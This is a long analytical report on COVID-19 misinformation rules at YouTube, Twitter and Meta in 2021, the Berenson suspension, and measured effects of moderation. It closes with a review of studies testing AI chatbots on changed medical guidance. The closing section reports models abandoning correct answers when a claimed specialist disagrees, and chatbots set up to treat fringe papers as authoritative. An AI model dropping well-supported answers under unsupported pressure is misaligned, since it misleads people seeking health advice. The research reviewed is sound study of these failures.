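The study included few vaccinated people infected with Alpha, so its estimate of their infectiousness is very uncertain, and these results do not show that the vaccines worked better against Delta. The multiplication is also approximate, because the Dutch results suggest that vaccinating the index case makes less difference when the contact is vaccinated too. But the estimates are far from zero for both variants.

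Using contact-tracing records from England, David Eyre and colleagues (2022) found that vaccination reduced onward transmission of both the Alpha and Delta variants, though less for Delta, and that the effect weakened in the months after the second dose. Delta was also inherently more contagious. *Effectiveness of BNT162b2 and ChAdOx1 against SARS-CoV-2 household transmission*, a study of English households from February to September 2021, found that the risk of transmission was 1.53 times as high with Delta as with Alpha.

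The studies disagree on the size of the effect partly because they are observational. Vaccinated people may behave differently at home or be less likely to get tested when they feel slightly ill. These biases make any single percentage unreliable, but they are unlikely to explain all the protection the studies found.

### Omicron

In December 2021 the Omicron variant displaced Delta in England within weeks. *Comparative transmission of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron (B.1.1.529) and Delta (B.1.617.2) variants* studied cases from one week of that month. People with Omicron infected 15.0 per cent of their household contacts, compared with 10.8 per cent for people with Delta. The gap was wider outside the household, at 8.2 per cent for Omicron and 3.7 per cent for Delta.

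The study also compared people who had received three vaccine doses with people who had received two. Within households, a third dose for either the infected person or the contact reduced transmission of Delta by 32 to 38 per cent, but reduced transmission of Omicron by only 12 to 22 per cent. These figures measure the added benefit of the third dose, not the total effect of vaccination, because the comparison group had also been vaccinated.

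The claim that vaccines don't prevent transmission therefore became more defensible over the year, mainly because the virus changed and protection faded. Walensky had also overstated the early evidence. A March estimate that vaccination would cut transmission by about 90 per cent was reasonable for the variants then circulating, but it needed revising by the autumn and again in December.

### The platforms' rules, month by month

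YouTube and Twitter worded their rules differently, and the fit between each rule and the evidence changed during 2021.

| Month | Evidence or official advice | Rule | Fit with the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Vaccination prevents about 90 per cent of infections; the CDC's director and spokesperson disagree about transmission | YouTube bars vaccine claims that contradict health authorities; Twitter starts to label misleading vaccine tweets | YouTube's rule gives no clear answer on transmission |
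| July | Vaccinated people spread Delta; the CDC asks them to wear masks again | YouTube's standard remains the authorities' current position | A warning about spread by vaccinated people now agrees with the CDC |
| September | Vaccinated people with Delta infect fewer household members in the Netherlands | YouTube bans the claim that vaccines "do not reduce transmission or contraction of disease" | The banned claim is false |
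| December | Omicron spreads more easily, and a third dose does less to slow it | Twitter's policy page lists the claim that vaccinated people can spread the virus as misleading, until Twitter corrects it | The listed claim is true |

YouTube's September wording was better than its critics acknowledged. It banned the claim that vaccines do not *reduce* transmission, which is stronger than the claim that they do not *stop* it, and the weaker claim could have been true. YouTube's announcement (2021) also exempted discussion of vaccine policies, new trials and past vaccine failures. Personal testimonials could stay up unless the channel showed a pattern of promoting vaccine hesitancy.

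But by December the rule's breadth had become a problem. A moderator applying it could easily have removed a video arguing that two doses from the previous spring did little to prevent Omicron infection, which was a serious scientific question. By September, YouTube had removed more than 130,000 videos under its COVID-19 vaccine policies, though it did not say how many concerned transmission.

Twitter's conditions for acting were stricter in some respects. It would act only on a claim of fact "expressed in definitive terms", and it treated a claim as false if experts such as public health authorities had confirmed that it was. *Coded excerpts illustrating social media platform responses to COVID-19 misinformation* (Krishnan, Gu and colleagues, 2021) reproduces these conditions. They excluded opinions and, on a strict reading, claims that the authorities had not yet assessed.

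The December entry on Twitter's page seems to have been a drafting mistake. Twitter told ABC10, another Californian television station, that the rule was meant to cover the false claim that vaccinated people shed the *vaccine*, and that it had never enforced the rule as written. The station's fact-checkers found no tweets flagged under the earlier wording, and a tweet from 15 December saying that vaccinated people could still spread COVID-19 carried no label. The mistake probably did little harm, but for a time Twitter's published rule contradicted what the CDC had been saying since July.

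### The suspension of Alex Berenson

Alex Berenson, a former *New York Times* reporter, became one of Twitter's best-known vaccine critics. He often linked to studies and government data, but his critics said he left out key context, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Did government overstep on COVID misinfo?* Twitter suspended him permanently on 28 August 2021, after a fifth strike.

Alex Berenson told The Washington Times (2021) that Twitter never told him which tweet had led to the fifth strike. He believed it was one from the same day that criticised vaccine mandates. "It doesn't stop infection. Or transmission," he had written of the vaccine, calling it at best "a therapeutic with a limited window of efficacy and terrible side effect profile". TheWrap's *Former New York Times Journalist Alex Berenson Back on Twitter* quotes those words, which he posted again on his return.

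The first part of Berenson's statement is true if "stop" means prevent completely, and the CDC had said much the same a month earlier. It is false if "stop" means reduce, and Berenson encouraged that interpretation by telling readers not to think of the product as a vaccine. The "limited window" was a good description of protection against infection, which did fade, but it left out the much stronger protection against severe disease, which was the main reason to be vaccinated.

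The rest of the tweet was weaker. A therapeutic treats people who are already ill, whereas these injections prevented many people from becoming ill, and Berenson himself wrote that people had to take them before illness. The vaccines can have serious side effects, such as myocarditis in some young men, but the evidence did not justify calling them "terrible" for people in general. Berenson also called mandates "insanity", which was an opinion that Twitter's rules did not cover. Evidence on transmission still matters to that opinion, since a mandate is easier to defend if vaccination also protects other people.

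The tweet was a poor basis for a permanent ban under Twitter's own conditions. It made definitive claims about infection and transmission, but health authorities had confirmed only one reading of those claims to be false. The ban also depended on four earlier strikes.

Government pressure also complicates the case. White House officials asked Twitter at an April 2021 briefing why Berenson "hadn't been kicked off", according to *Settlements-as-Spin* (DiResta, 2026), a commentary critical of his lawsuits. Twitter answered that he had not broken its rules. The Christian Science Monitor reports that Twitter first suspended him in mid-July, hours after President Biden said the platforms were "killing people".

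Scott Gottlieb, a Pfizer board member and former head of the FDA, made the complaint closest in time to the permanent ban when he flagged a Berenson tweet to Twitter's lobbyist. Berenson told a Senate committee that, days before the ban, this lobbyist had written of wanting to keep the White House "target off our back". If Berenson quoted the message fairly, it is good evidence that the lobbyist was thinking about political pressure. It does not show that officials ordered the ban, and DiResta notes that senior Twitter executives were saying the next morning that the ban should not have happened.

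Berenson sued Twitter in December 2021, and they settled the following summer. Twitter restored his account and said that his tweets "should not have led to his account's suspension at that time", as quoted in NTD's *Twitter reinstates journalist Alex Berenson, who immediately posts about COVID-19 vaccines*. Berenson told the Senate that the company had admitted he had not broken its rules, which goes further than Twitter's statement. Twitter may have been conceding a procedural fault. Berenson has argued that a permanent suspension required approval from the company's leadership, according to California Insider's *US government settles with former NYT reporter in censorship case*. Either way, Twitter did not say that his claims about vaccines were correct. It reinstated him before Elon Musk bought the company, so the change of owner cannot explain the decision.

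Berenson also sued federal officials. Bloomberg Law's *Journalist loses Biden-era Covid-19 social media speech lawsuit* reports that a judge dismissed the case in 2025 because Berenson lacked standing. In May 2026 the Trump administration settled with him for $150,000. Under the agreement, the settlement is not an admission of liability or evidence that any of his allegations are true.

### The overstatement that the rules left alone

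For most of 2021, the claims that vaccines stop transmission and that they have no effect on it were both false. In March the second claim was much further from the evidence than the first, but by December the gap had narrowed. The platforms acted against people who denied that vaccines worked, but none is known to have penalised anyone for saying vaccinated people could not spread the virus.

YouTube at some point banned claims that any group "cannot transmit the virus", a ban that could have applied to both errors. Read literally, it covered Walensky's remark in March. But the ban was part of a rule against contradicting health authorities, and a moderator applying that rule would have been very unlikely to remove a statement by the director of the CDC. A platform that judges truth by what an authority says has no independent way to notice when that authority overstates its case.

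The companies could reply that they were trying to prevent harm, and that putting people off a vaccine that greatly reduces deaths does more harm than exaggerating its benefits. That comparison is probably right, but exaggeration carried risks too. A vaccinated person who believed they could not carry the virus had no reason to take a test before visiting a frail relative. In July 2021, the CDC was worried enough about vaccinated people spreading the virus to ask them to wear masks again.

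## Measured effects: what moderation and official reversals did

Researchers have either compared what happened after a rule change with what earlier trends would have led them to expect, or measured how single posts affect readers and then counted how many people saw such posts. These methods are indirect because nobody could observe Facebook both with and without COVID-19 rules during the pandemic. The main studies are about vaccines, so they offer little direct evidence on the rules about masks or the origin of the virus.

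### Facebook before and after the vaccine bans

In 2019, before the pandemic, Facebook began showing vaccine misinformation to fewer people without deleting it. Researchers tracked 172 pro- and anti-vaccine pages before and after the change, and Advanced Science News' *Vaccine misinformation moderately curbed by new Facebook policy* reports a moderate fall in likes on the anti-vaccine pages.

Deletion had less clear results. Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues (2023), in *The efficacy of Facebook’s vaccine misinformation policies and architecture*, tracked 216 public pages and 100 public groups that mainly discussed vaccines. They selected the pages and groups in November 2020, just before Facebook started to delete false claims about COVID-19 vaccines, and tracked them until February 2022. They used the previous year's activity to project how many posts and how much engagement (likes, comments,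 shares and other reactions) there would have been if nothing had changed. The table gives the actual figures as a percentage of the projections, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Type of page or group | Posts | Engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-vaccine pages | 49 (45 to 53) | 73 (28 to 190) |
| Anti-vaccine groups | 32 (27 to 38) | 133 (105 to 169) |
| Pro-vaccine pages | 72 (67 to 76) | 78 (69 to 88) |
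| Pro-vaccine groups | 115 (92 to 145) | 109 (97 to 123) |

The number of anti-vaccine posts fell sharply, but engagement with them did not clearly fall. The groups had a third as many posts as expected but a third more total engagement, so each post drew roughly four times the expected engagement.

Broniatowski and colleagues think people still wanted this content and that Facebook's design made it easy to find. The people who run a page can also run groups, and members can post the same link in several places at once, so other copies remain if Facebook deletes one. Links to BitChute, Rumble and Gab, which had looser rules, roughly tripled. Anatoliy Gruzd and colleagues studied another route, in which a Facebook user follows a post to a YouTube video and then sees what YouTube recommends next. They found that anti-vaccine videos kept spreading on both platforms despite the companies' efforts,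 according to Social Media Lab's *New Study Finds COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation Persists on Facebook & YouTube* (2023).

These results do not prove that deletion failed. For anti-vaccine pages, the interval runs from a 72 per cent fall in engagement to a 90 per cent rise. The result for groups is firmer, but vaccination started a few weeks after the bans, and interest in vaccines would have grown even without the bans. Comparing anti-vaccine groups with pro-vaccine ones should allow for this. On that comparison, engagement was 22 per cent higher, with an interval from 6 per cent lower to 56 per cent higher, but the sample had only eight pro-vaccine groups.

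The study also found that posts alleging severe reactions to COVID-19 vaccines made up a larger share of what remained on anti-vaccine pages. Blaming Facebook's policy for this would be unfair, because hardly anyone outside the trials had received a COVID-19 vaccine before December 2020.

By February 2022, 12 of the 102 pro-vaccine pages and 3 of the 8 pro-vaccine groups had also disappeared. This may have had nothing to do with misinformation, but it is a reason not to count every removal as a success.

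### Twitter's removals and strikes

Twitter started removing vaccine misinformation in December 2020 and added a strike system in March 2021, so researchers could study the two changes separately. *Explaining Twitter’s inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 400 million tweets and sorted the accounts into 25 communities by who retweeted whom.

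The odds that a vaccine tweet came from the community of the most prominent American sceptics were 67 per cent below the projection in the first phase and 22 per cent below it once the strikes began. But other sceptical communities grew, and sceptics' combined share of the sampled tweets rose from about 25 per cent before the policies to about 60 per cent by the end of 2022. Their retweet rate also rose, from about one retweet for every 500 followers to one for every 200.

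Something similar happened after 8 January 2021, when Twitter closed 70,000 accounts, including President Trump's, following the attack on the US Capitol. An earlier study found that the closures reduced misinformation on the platform. The 2025 analysis confirms a steep drop in vaccine tweets from the community around Trump's account, but two neighbouring communities of right-wing influencers and commentators later became much more active.

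The growth in the sceptics' share is weaker evidence than it looks, because the share would have risen from 25 to 60 per cent if sceptics had kept tweeting at the same rate and everyone else had cut back by about three quarters. People who favoured vaccines may well have lost interest once vaccinated. But that would not explain why each sceptical tweet spread further.

Vaccine mandates are another possible cause of the increases. Broniatowski and colleagues find it implausible that an outside event hid a real benefit, because it would have had to stir up only the sceptics, at the right time and for long enough. But mandates lasted for months and gave sceptics a grievance that their opponents did not share. One of the largest increases was among Canadian sceptics, and in early 2022 truck drivers occupied the centre of Ottawa to protest against a vaccine mandate. The researchers avoid saying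 that Twitter's rules caused the increases.

The paper also notes that sceptical accounts talked more about civil liberties and politics during the strikes. It tentatively suggests this was a backlash against moderation, but it could also have been a reaction to the mandates.

The Twitter data end in December 2022, about three weeks after Twitter stopped enforcing its rules, so they cannot be used to measure the effect of ending the rules. Outsiders have even less data from Meta. The Facebook study relied on CrowdTangle, a Meta tool that let researchers search public posts, which Meta closed in August 2024, five months before it announced the end of fact-checking in the United States.

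### How much harm false posts did

Engagement matters mainly because of what readers do afterwards. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, estimated the effect of vaccine stories on people's willingness to be vaccinated. They reasoned that a story's total effect depends on how persuasive it is and how many people see it, so they measured the two separately and multiplied them.

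VaccineNation's *study investigates facebook vaccine misinformation* describes two experiments on persuasion. In the first, 8,603 Americans said how willing they were to take a COVID-19 vaccine before and after seeing either a neutral post or one of 40 items that fact-checkers had debunked. A single false item lowered willingness by 1.5 percentage points on average.

In the second experiment, 10,122 Americans saw items from a set of 90 vaccine stories, some true and some false, that Facebook users had shared widely. Other people rated each headline for qualities such as how surprising or plausible it was. The only quality that consistently predicted the effect was how strongly the headline suggested that the vaccine was bad for one's health. Once the researchers took this into account, whether the story was true or false made no significant difference.

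They then used ratings and machine learning to predict the effect of 13,206 links about the vaccine that people had shared on Facebook in the first three months of 2021, and multiplied each prediction by the link's views. Links that fact-checkers had flagged had 8.7 million views, or 0.3 per cent of the 2.7 billion total.

Facebook had 233 million users in the United States, so the 8.7 million views of flagged links come to about one view for every 27 users. If each view lowers willingness to be vaccinated by 1.5 points, the average drop across all users is about 0.06 points. This is close to the published figure of 0.05 points, according to CIDRAP's *Study*, a report from the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre. Unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine lowered willingness by 2.28 points, 46 times as much, because far more people saw them, though they were less persuasive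 per view.

Many of these stories were accurate. One of the most influential was a *Chicago Tribune* article about a healthy doctor who died after being vaccinated. The death was real, but readers could easily overestimate the risk. A rule against false claims would not apply to such a story, although Meta did demote some shocking accounts of events that might be true.

The researchers also calculated that about three million more Americans would have been vaccinated if nobody had seen the sceptical stories, a figure that MIT Sloan (2024) calls exploratory. That caution is warranted because people reported their intentions just after reading a headline, and the effect may have worn off within days. The researchers also assumed that a headline read in a survey works like one seen while scrolling. On the other hand, the data covered only links, so the figure leaves out the effects of videos,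 photographs and plain text.

Campaigners had blamed 12 people for much of the anti-vaccine material online, but Meta had its own evidence that they mattered less than people thought. *How We’re Taking Action Against Vaccine Misinformation Superspreaders* (2021) put their share at about 0.05 per cent of views of vaccine-related content on Facebook. Vaccine-related content includes posts by health agencies and newspapers, so the 12 could still have accounted for a much larger share of the anti-vaccine content.

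### The case that removal reduced harm

Someone who thinks the bans saved lives can accept nearly all of these findings. False posts did persuade people, and flagged links did more damage per view than unflagged ones. Few people saw flagged links, perhaps because Facebook was hiding them. Allen and colleagues attribute the low view counts to some mixture of weak interest and demotion by Facebook, according to VaccineNation.

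If demotion had cut views of flagged links by 90%, those links would have had 87 million views without it, and willingness to be vaccinated would have been about a further half a percentage point lower. That is roughly a million people in the United States, at a time when COVID-19 was killing thousands of Americans a day. Facebook also deleted posts outright, and those it deleted early never built up views that could be counted.

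Rare but serious harms also get lost in averages. If a post persuades ten people to drink bleach, that won't show up in any study of vaccination intentions or engagement, but preventing it is worth losing the post. Most of the banned claims were false, so the public lost very little knowledge when platforms deleted them.

Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. *Effects of Antivaccine Tweets on COVID-19 Vaccinations, Cases, and Deaths* (2024) links the location of anti-vaccine tweets to vaccinations and cases in each US county, using an epidemic model in which exposure to the tweets can make people hesitant. These data are closer to real behaviour than survey answers are. But counties where people see many such tweets also differ from other counties in other ways, including their politics, and a model can only adjust for the differences its designers think of.

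I find nothing in these studies that rules the argument out, and its weak point is the size of the effect.

The tenfold cut is an assumption, and nobody outside Meta knows the true figure. Meta could have measured it by exempting a random sample of users from demotion. It ran a similar experiment on its labels.

### Labels and Community Notes

Meta told the Oversight Board that it had tested its neutral labels, which appeared on COVID-19 posts and linked to official information, by dividing users worldwide into four groups. The first continued to see the labels without limit, the second saw each type of label at most once every three days, the third at most once every 30 days, and the fourth saw none. Meta reported that the prevalence of COVID-19 misinformation was not higher by a statistically significant amount in the groups that saw fewer labels or none.

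People who saw each label once every 30 days looked at the labels longest and were the most likely to click through to the official information. The others apparently learned to ignore the labels because they saw them so often. Meta adopted the 30-day limit in December 2022 and later dropped the labels.

The experiment is good evidence that the labels did not reduce the amount of misinformation in circulation. There was little reason to expect that they would, because a link to an official page does not remove a false post or stop anyone from sharing it. Prevalence also does not measure whether the labels made readers better informed. The result comes from late in the pandemic, when most people had already made up their minds about the vaccines.

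Warning screens, which covered posts that fact-checkers had rated false or altered, probably did more. Over 90 days in late 2022, only 10 per cent of Facebook users uncovered the post, compared with 43 per cent of Instagram users. Across all fact-check labels, 3 per cent of Facebook users and 19 per cent of Instagram users clicked to see why the post had its rating.

Volunteers write the corrections in Community Notes, and X shows a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. A team led by researchers at the University of California, San Diego, randomly sampled 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines from the feature's first year. The reviewers, who included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, judged 97 per cent of the notes entirely accurate, 2 per cent partly accurate and 0.5 per cent inaccurate, according to ASCP's *Community Notes On X Debunk COVID-19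 Vaccine Misinformation, Study Finds* (2024). About half of the notes cited highly credible sources, and 7 per cent cited poor ones.

This is an impressive record for anonymous volunteers, but the sample excluded false posts that had no note. The Washington Times reports that the number of notes on COVID-19 vaccines rose from 22 to 186 a month over the year. That is still very few for a platform of that size. The posts with notes had about a million views each, and some of those views must have come before the note appeared. The study did not test whether readers changed their minds.

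The timing also made accuracy easier. By 2023 researchers had studied the vaccines for more than two years, and a volunteer could look up the answer on the FDA's website. Nobody knows how accurate such notes would have been about masks in March 2020, when the official pages overstated what was known.

### What reversals do to trust

An authority that states something too firmly and then has to take it back may lose trust it needs later. Two sets of randomised experiments have tested this.

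In 2022 Eleonore Batteux and colleagues published *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, an online trial with 328 British adults. Some participants read a government announcement that was certain about how well a COVID-19 vaccine worked, and others read one that admitted uncertainty. Everyone then saw information that conflicted with the announcement. Trust in the government and willingness to be vaccinated both fell about a third of a standard deviation further among those who had read the certain version. A randomly chosen person from that group would have lost more trust than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 60 per cent of the time.

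*Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, 2020) reports five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans about projections of the pandemic's course. Playing down the uncertainty could raise support for science-based policy in the short term, but a later reversal could weaken that gain or even reduce trust in science. Stressing the uncertainty could also erode trust in some contexts. An official who wants people to act today is therefore tempted to sound certain, and risks losing support or trust only if the evidence changes.

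Both experiments measured reactions within a short survey, and neither tested moderation, so they cannot show whether a platform that deletes a claim and later allows it does more damage than an official who changes their mind. It plausibly does, because the people whose posts it deleted have a personal grievance.

The Pew Research Center found that the share of American adults with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 87 per cent in April 2020 to 73 per cent in October 2023, and was 76 per cent a year later. The fall can't be attributed to moderation from these figures, because the same people lived through school closures, vaccine mandates, reversals of official advice and a bitter election, and there was no comparable group whose platforms left COVID-19 posts alone. Trust in the health agencies has become even harder to interpret since 2025, because they have new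 leaders and have changed some of their vaccine advice.

### What nobody has measured

No published study estimates how many of the posts that platforms removed were correct, and the number can't be worked out from Meta's count of successful appeals. If 1 per cent of Meta's 27 million removals were of true or reasonable statements, that would be 270,000 posts. The 1 per cent is only an illustration, and the real share could be far lower or several times higher.

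Meta could check its removals without much difficulty by giving independent experts a random sample of the removed posts, hiding which rule each had broken, and asking them to judge each post against the evidence available on the day. The experts would disagree about some posts, and the extent of their disagreement would also be useful. Outside researchers cannot do this because they cannot see deleted posts. Many of the people the Oversight Board consulted complained of the same lack of data about the effects of Meta's policies.

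The effect on debate is even harder to measure, because posts people decided not to write leave no record. Facebook's ban on claims that the virus was man-made was in force when 18 scientists published a letter in *Science* calling for a proper investigation of the virus's origin, so the ban did not end discussion of the question among researchers. But scientists who could publish in a leading journal needed Facebook less than most people did, and nobody has counted the colleagues who considered joining the debate but chose not to.

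## Tests of AI models: answers when knowledge has changed or is disputed

OpenAI reports that more than 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice, according to *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026). A chatbot can fail these users by repeating advice that experts have abandoned, or by dropping a well-supported answer because a user or a source contradicts it. Researchers have tested for both failures, but mostly on subjects other than COVID-19.

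### How a model comes to hold a consensus

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that developers train to predict the next word in a large collection of text. The more often a statement appears in that text, the more likely the model is to reproduce it. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large language models eroding science understanding* that mainstream science dominates online writing about technical subjects, so a model's most likely answer is usually the mainstream one.

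Older findings can also appear more often than newer ones in a model's training text. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, searched the training text of OLMo 2, which is public, for the titles of Cochrane reviews. Titles of older reviews tended to appear more often, probably because websites and later papers had had more time to mention them. If Cochrane has since changed a review's conclusion, the training text may contain the old conclusion more often than the new one.

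It is hard to predict how this affects answers about COVID-19. WHO changed its early advice against masks for healthy people after only a few months, and people have had years to write about masks since.

The second influence is human feedback. Developers ask people which of two answers is better, then adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. This affects style as well as content. Vladika and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, kept referring to "studies" without naming any, and they suspect it learned to do this from human feedback. If the people rating the answers treat official advice as correct, the model will learn to repeat it even where the evidence is weak.

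Many chatbots also search the web and add the pages they find to the user's question before answering, which can make up for old training text. Over two weeks in February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 questions about that day's BBC News reports, and the best chose the right answer from a list more than 90 per cent of the time. But the answer from a chatbot that searches depends on which pages it finds, and the model may ignore them and answer from its training text.

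### Outdated answers from memory

Cochrane updates many of its reviews as new studies appear. Vladika and colleagues collected the review abstracts from 2000 to January 2024 and found 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once, 512 of which had a changed verdict. In 2011, for example, reviewers wanted better trials before saying whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019 they thought the drugs might help a little.

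These 512 questions make up a test called MedChangeQA. The researchers asked eight models, without letting them search, whether the evidence supported each claim, refuted it or was insufficient. Depending on the model, 32.0 to 40.6 per cent of answers matched the outdated verdict.

Those figures look worse than they are, because guessing among the three possible answers would match the outdated verdict about a third of the time. Cochrane's most common old verdict was "not enough information" (237 of the 512), so a model that always gave this answer would match 46 per cent of the outdated verdicts without remembering any reviews. The models also did little better than guessing against the newest verdicts, so the test shows more clearly that they knew little about these questions than that they had memorised old answers.

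Other results in the study are better evidence of outdated memory. In their explanations, the models often cited old reviews, some about ten years old. Across all 16,501 questions, average scores were lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year. The models' training text ran into 2023, so most of the reviews from those years already existed when developers collected it.

OLMo 2's results fit poorly with the idea that frequency explains the errors. Its training text mentions older reviews more often, yet it gave the smallest share of outdated answers and scored slightly better against the newest verdicts than against the old ones. Developers have since replaced all eight models, so the percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots.

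### Noticing a change and applying it

A model that can read the latest guidance may still apply it badly. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, using ChronoEvo, a collection of 1,709 changes to clinical guidelines. Some added or withdrew a recommendation, and others altered a dose, the strength of the advice or the patients it covered.

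In the main test, the researchers gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline. The test therefore measures whether a model can use new guidance, not whether it can remember or find it. GPT-5 graded each answer on whether it reflected the change (recognition), was clinically correct, and included every clinically important part of the revision (full incorporation). The table shows four of the models.

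| Model | Recognition (per cent) | Clinically correct (per cent) | Full incorporation (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0 | 91.6 | 77.9 |
| Phi-4 | 93.9 | 84.6 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8 | 80.2 | 58.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4 | 74.0 | 50.7 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the test, missed very few changes but fully applied fewer than four in five. Larger models generally did better on all three measures, but the gap between recognizing a change and fully applying it did not shrink significantly with size in any model family.

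GPT-5.6 Sol gave incomplete answers 22.1 per cent of the time but clinically incorrect ones only 8.4 per cent of the time, so well over half of its incomplete answers must have been clinically correct. The results were less reassuring when two clinicians checked a sample of 300 answers. They judged 144 incomplete, and 61 of those clinically incorrect. By design, the sample included extra cases of some kinds of change, so these figures do not apply to the whole collection.

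GPT-5 had also helped build the collection, which could have biased its grading. But when GPT-5.6 Sol regraded Qwen3-4B's answers, the gap was almost the same (31.4 percentage points instead of 32.3), and the clinicians found a larger gap in their sample.

A model can state that advice has changed and then repeat part of the old advice. Zeng and colleagues studied only the answers, so they cannot say what happens inside the model. One likely reason is that recognising a change is easier than applying it. A model can recognise a revision by spotting one difference, but to apply it, the model has to work out which parts of the old advice still hold, which have lapsed and what conditions now apply. A chatbot that summarised WHO's June 2020 advice as "WHO now recommends masks for the public" would have recognised the change but omitted the condition that the virus had to be spreading in the area.

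Small error rates also add up when a revision has several parts. If a model gets each of five parts right 95 per cent of the time, it gets all five right only 77 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per part, that falls to 59 per cent. The number of parts is an assumption, but Zeng and colleagues found that models were less likely to incorporate longer recommendations in full.

Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in only 5.9 per cent of its answers and blended old and new advice in 4.5 per cent, but 41.5 per cent were incomplete. Most incomplete answers therefore left out or distorted new content. Outdated content was most common where a guideline had changed the strength or certainty of its advice (10.7 per cent) and least common where the advice was entirely new (3.0 per cent). This is a concern for COVID-19 because many of the changes in claims about masks and vaccines were changes in certainty.

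The researchers also told Qwen3-4B to give the updated evidence priority over the old advice. Answers with outdated content fell from 5.9 to 4.3 per cent, and clinically correct answers rose from 80.2 to 82.6 per cent. Answers that fully incorporated the updated evidence rose only from 58.5 to 59.3 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They tried this with only one small model, so a stronger model or a better instruction might produce larger gains.

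Developers can also retrain a model on the new guidance. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026), Huang, Quan and colleagues at iFlytek, a Chinese technology company, compared ways of updating Qwen3-4B with American cancer guidelines. Before any update, the model correctly answered 57.6 per cent of questions about the stage of a patient's cancer. Letting it look up guideline text raised the score to about 60 per cent, and training it on exam questions that involve matching several cases to a shared list of answers raised the score to 64.8 per cent.

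The look-up methods also cut the model's score on a general test of conversations with clinicians by a fifth or more. Two methods that edit particular facts inside the model cut the score by more than half, while the exam-style training raised it slightly. The model was small, and a larger one may handle retrieved text better.

An outdated test can make such an update look like a failure. After the exam-style training, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 44.8 to 58.4 per cent on lung-cancer questions with current answers, but fell from 32.7 to 23.2 per cent on an older set whose answer key largely reflected superseded guidelines.

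### Giving way to a source or an expert

Retrieved sources can also lead a model away from a sound consensus. Without retraining the underlying model, GPT-5.1, Collins and colleagues set up two versions of ChatGPT, each with ten fringe physics papers and instructions to treat them as authoritative. Physicists scored the answers out of ten for correctness, mostly giving these versions 2 or less and ordinary ChatGPT 7 or more. The wrong answers were fluent and detailed, and the researchers saw no reason why a non-specialist would doubt them, though they did not test this.

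The experiment shows how easily whoever sets up a chatbot can choose which authority it follows. It is weak evidence of how often ordinary chatbots promote fringe science, because the researchers told theirs to promote it. A company could use the same method to make a chatbot follow a single health agency, and the chatbot would repeat that agency's mistakes just as fluently.

Models also give way to sources described as experts. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, gave five models 1,989 yes-or-no questions in medicine, science and law, each with a passage meant to settle the answer. After a model answered, they told it that another assistant disagreed, but gave no reason. In one version, they described that assistant as a specialist in the field. The "expert" was therefore a single dissenter who always contradicted the model, unlike a group of experts who disagree among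 themselves.

GPT-4o mini abandoned 10.0 per cent of its correct answers when an anonymous dissenter objected and 16.9 per cent when a specialist did. All five models were 1.9 to 16.1 percentage points less accurate after the specialist's objection.

A model that readily reverses its answers loses accuracy because it starts with many correct answers and few wrong ones. Suppose a fraction *a* of its first answers are correct, and it then reverses a fraction *h* of the correct answers and a fraction *b* of the wrong ones. Because there are only two possible answers, reversing a wrong one makes it right, so accuracy changes by (1 − *a*)*b* − *ah*. This is positive only if *b*/*h* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*).

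For a model that starts with 900 correct answers out of 1,000, this ratio is nine. If it reverses 5 per cent of its correct answers, it loses 45 and has to fix 45 of its 100 wrong answers to break even. All five models reversed wrong answers more readily than correct ones, but not by enough to break even. Claude Opus 4.8, which Tang and Lin tested on a smaller set of 250 questions, was the only model selective enough to avoid a loss.

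Newer models seem less influenced by whether a dissenter is called a specialist. When the anonymous and the specialist dissenter gave the same argument, the word "specialist" increased reversals by 4.4 to 5.6 percentage points in three commercial models and by an average of 2.0 points in four more recent models. Some of this sensitivity to the source is appropriate, since the models also responded to statements about how reliable the source was.

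In these tests the model was given the evidence, and deferring to an unsupported assertion made its answers worse. Similarly, a model given both the CDC director's March 2021 remark about vaccinated people and the study behind it would have needed to follow the study to answer well.

### Holding firm against sceptical users

Another worry is that a chatbot will resort to false balance when a user doubts established science. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) looked for this in 135,000 answers from three small open models, Llama, Qwen and Mistral. The questions were about climate change, evolution and vaccine safety in general. Cheon kept each question the same but varied the user's attitude from neutral to strongly sceptical.

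On climate change, none of the models backed away from the consensus in a single exchange. When the user was strongly sceptical, Llama used nearly three times as much language asserting the consensus, Qwen used somewhat more while softening its tone, and Mistral hardly changed.

Cheon then trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether it was processing a neutral or a sceptical message. The classifier was right every time for Llama and Qwen but only 72 per cent of the time for Mistral, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Cheon concludes that Mistral seemed steady because its internal activity barely reflected the user's doubt.

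That conclusion is plausible but goes a little beyond the data. The 72 per cent result means that Mistral's internal activity carried some trace of the scepticism. Mistral also began to assert the consensus more strongly after five increasingly sceptical messages, so it could respond to doubt if there was enough of it. Cheon tried to confirm the role of this internal signal by altering it in Llama, but the result was inconclusive.

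A model may hold firm on one subject but not on another. Under sceptical pressure, Llama rebutted climate myths more strongly but vaccine myths slightly more weakly. In longer conversations about climate change, it corrected myths more firmly but stated basic facts less firmly, although Cheon tested this with only a modest number of questions. Nobody has shown whether large commercial models behave the same way.

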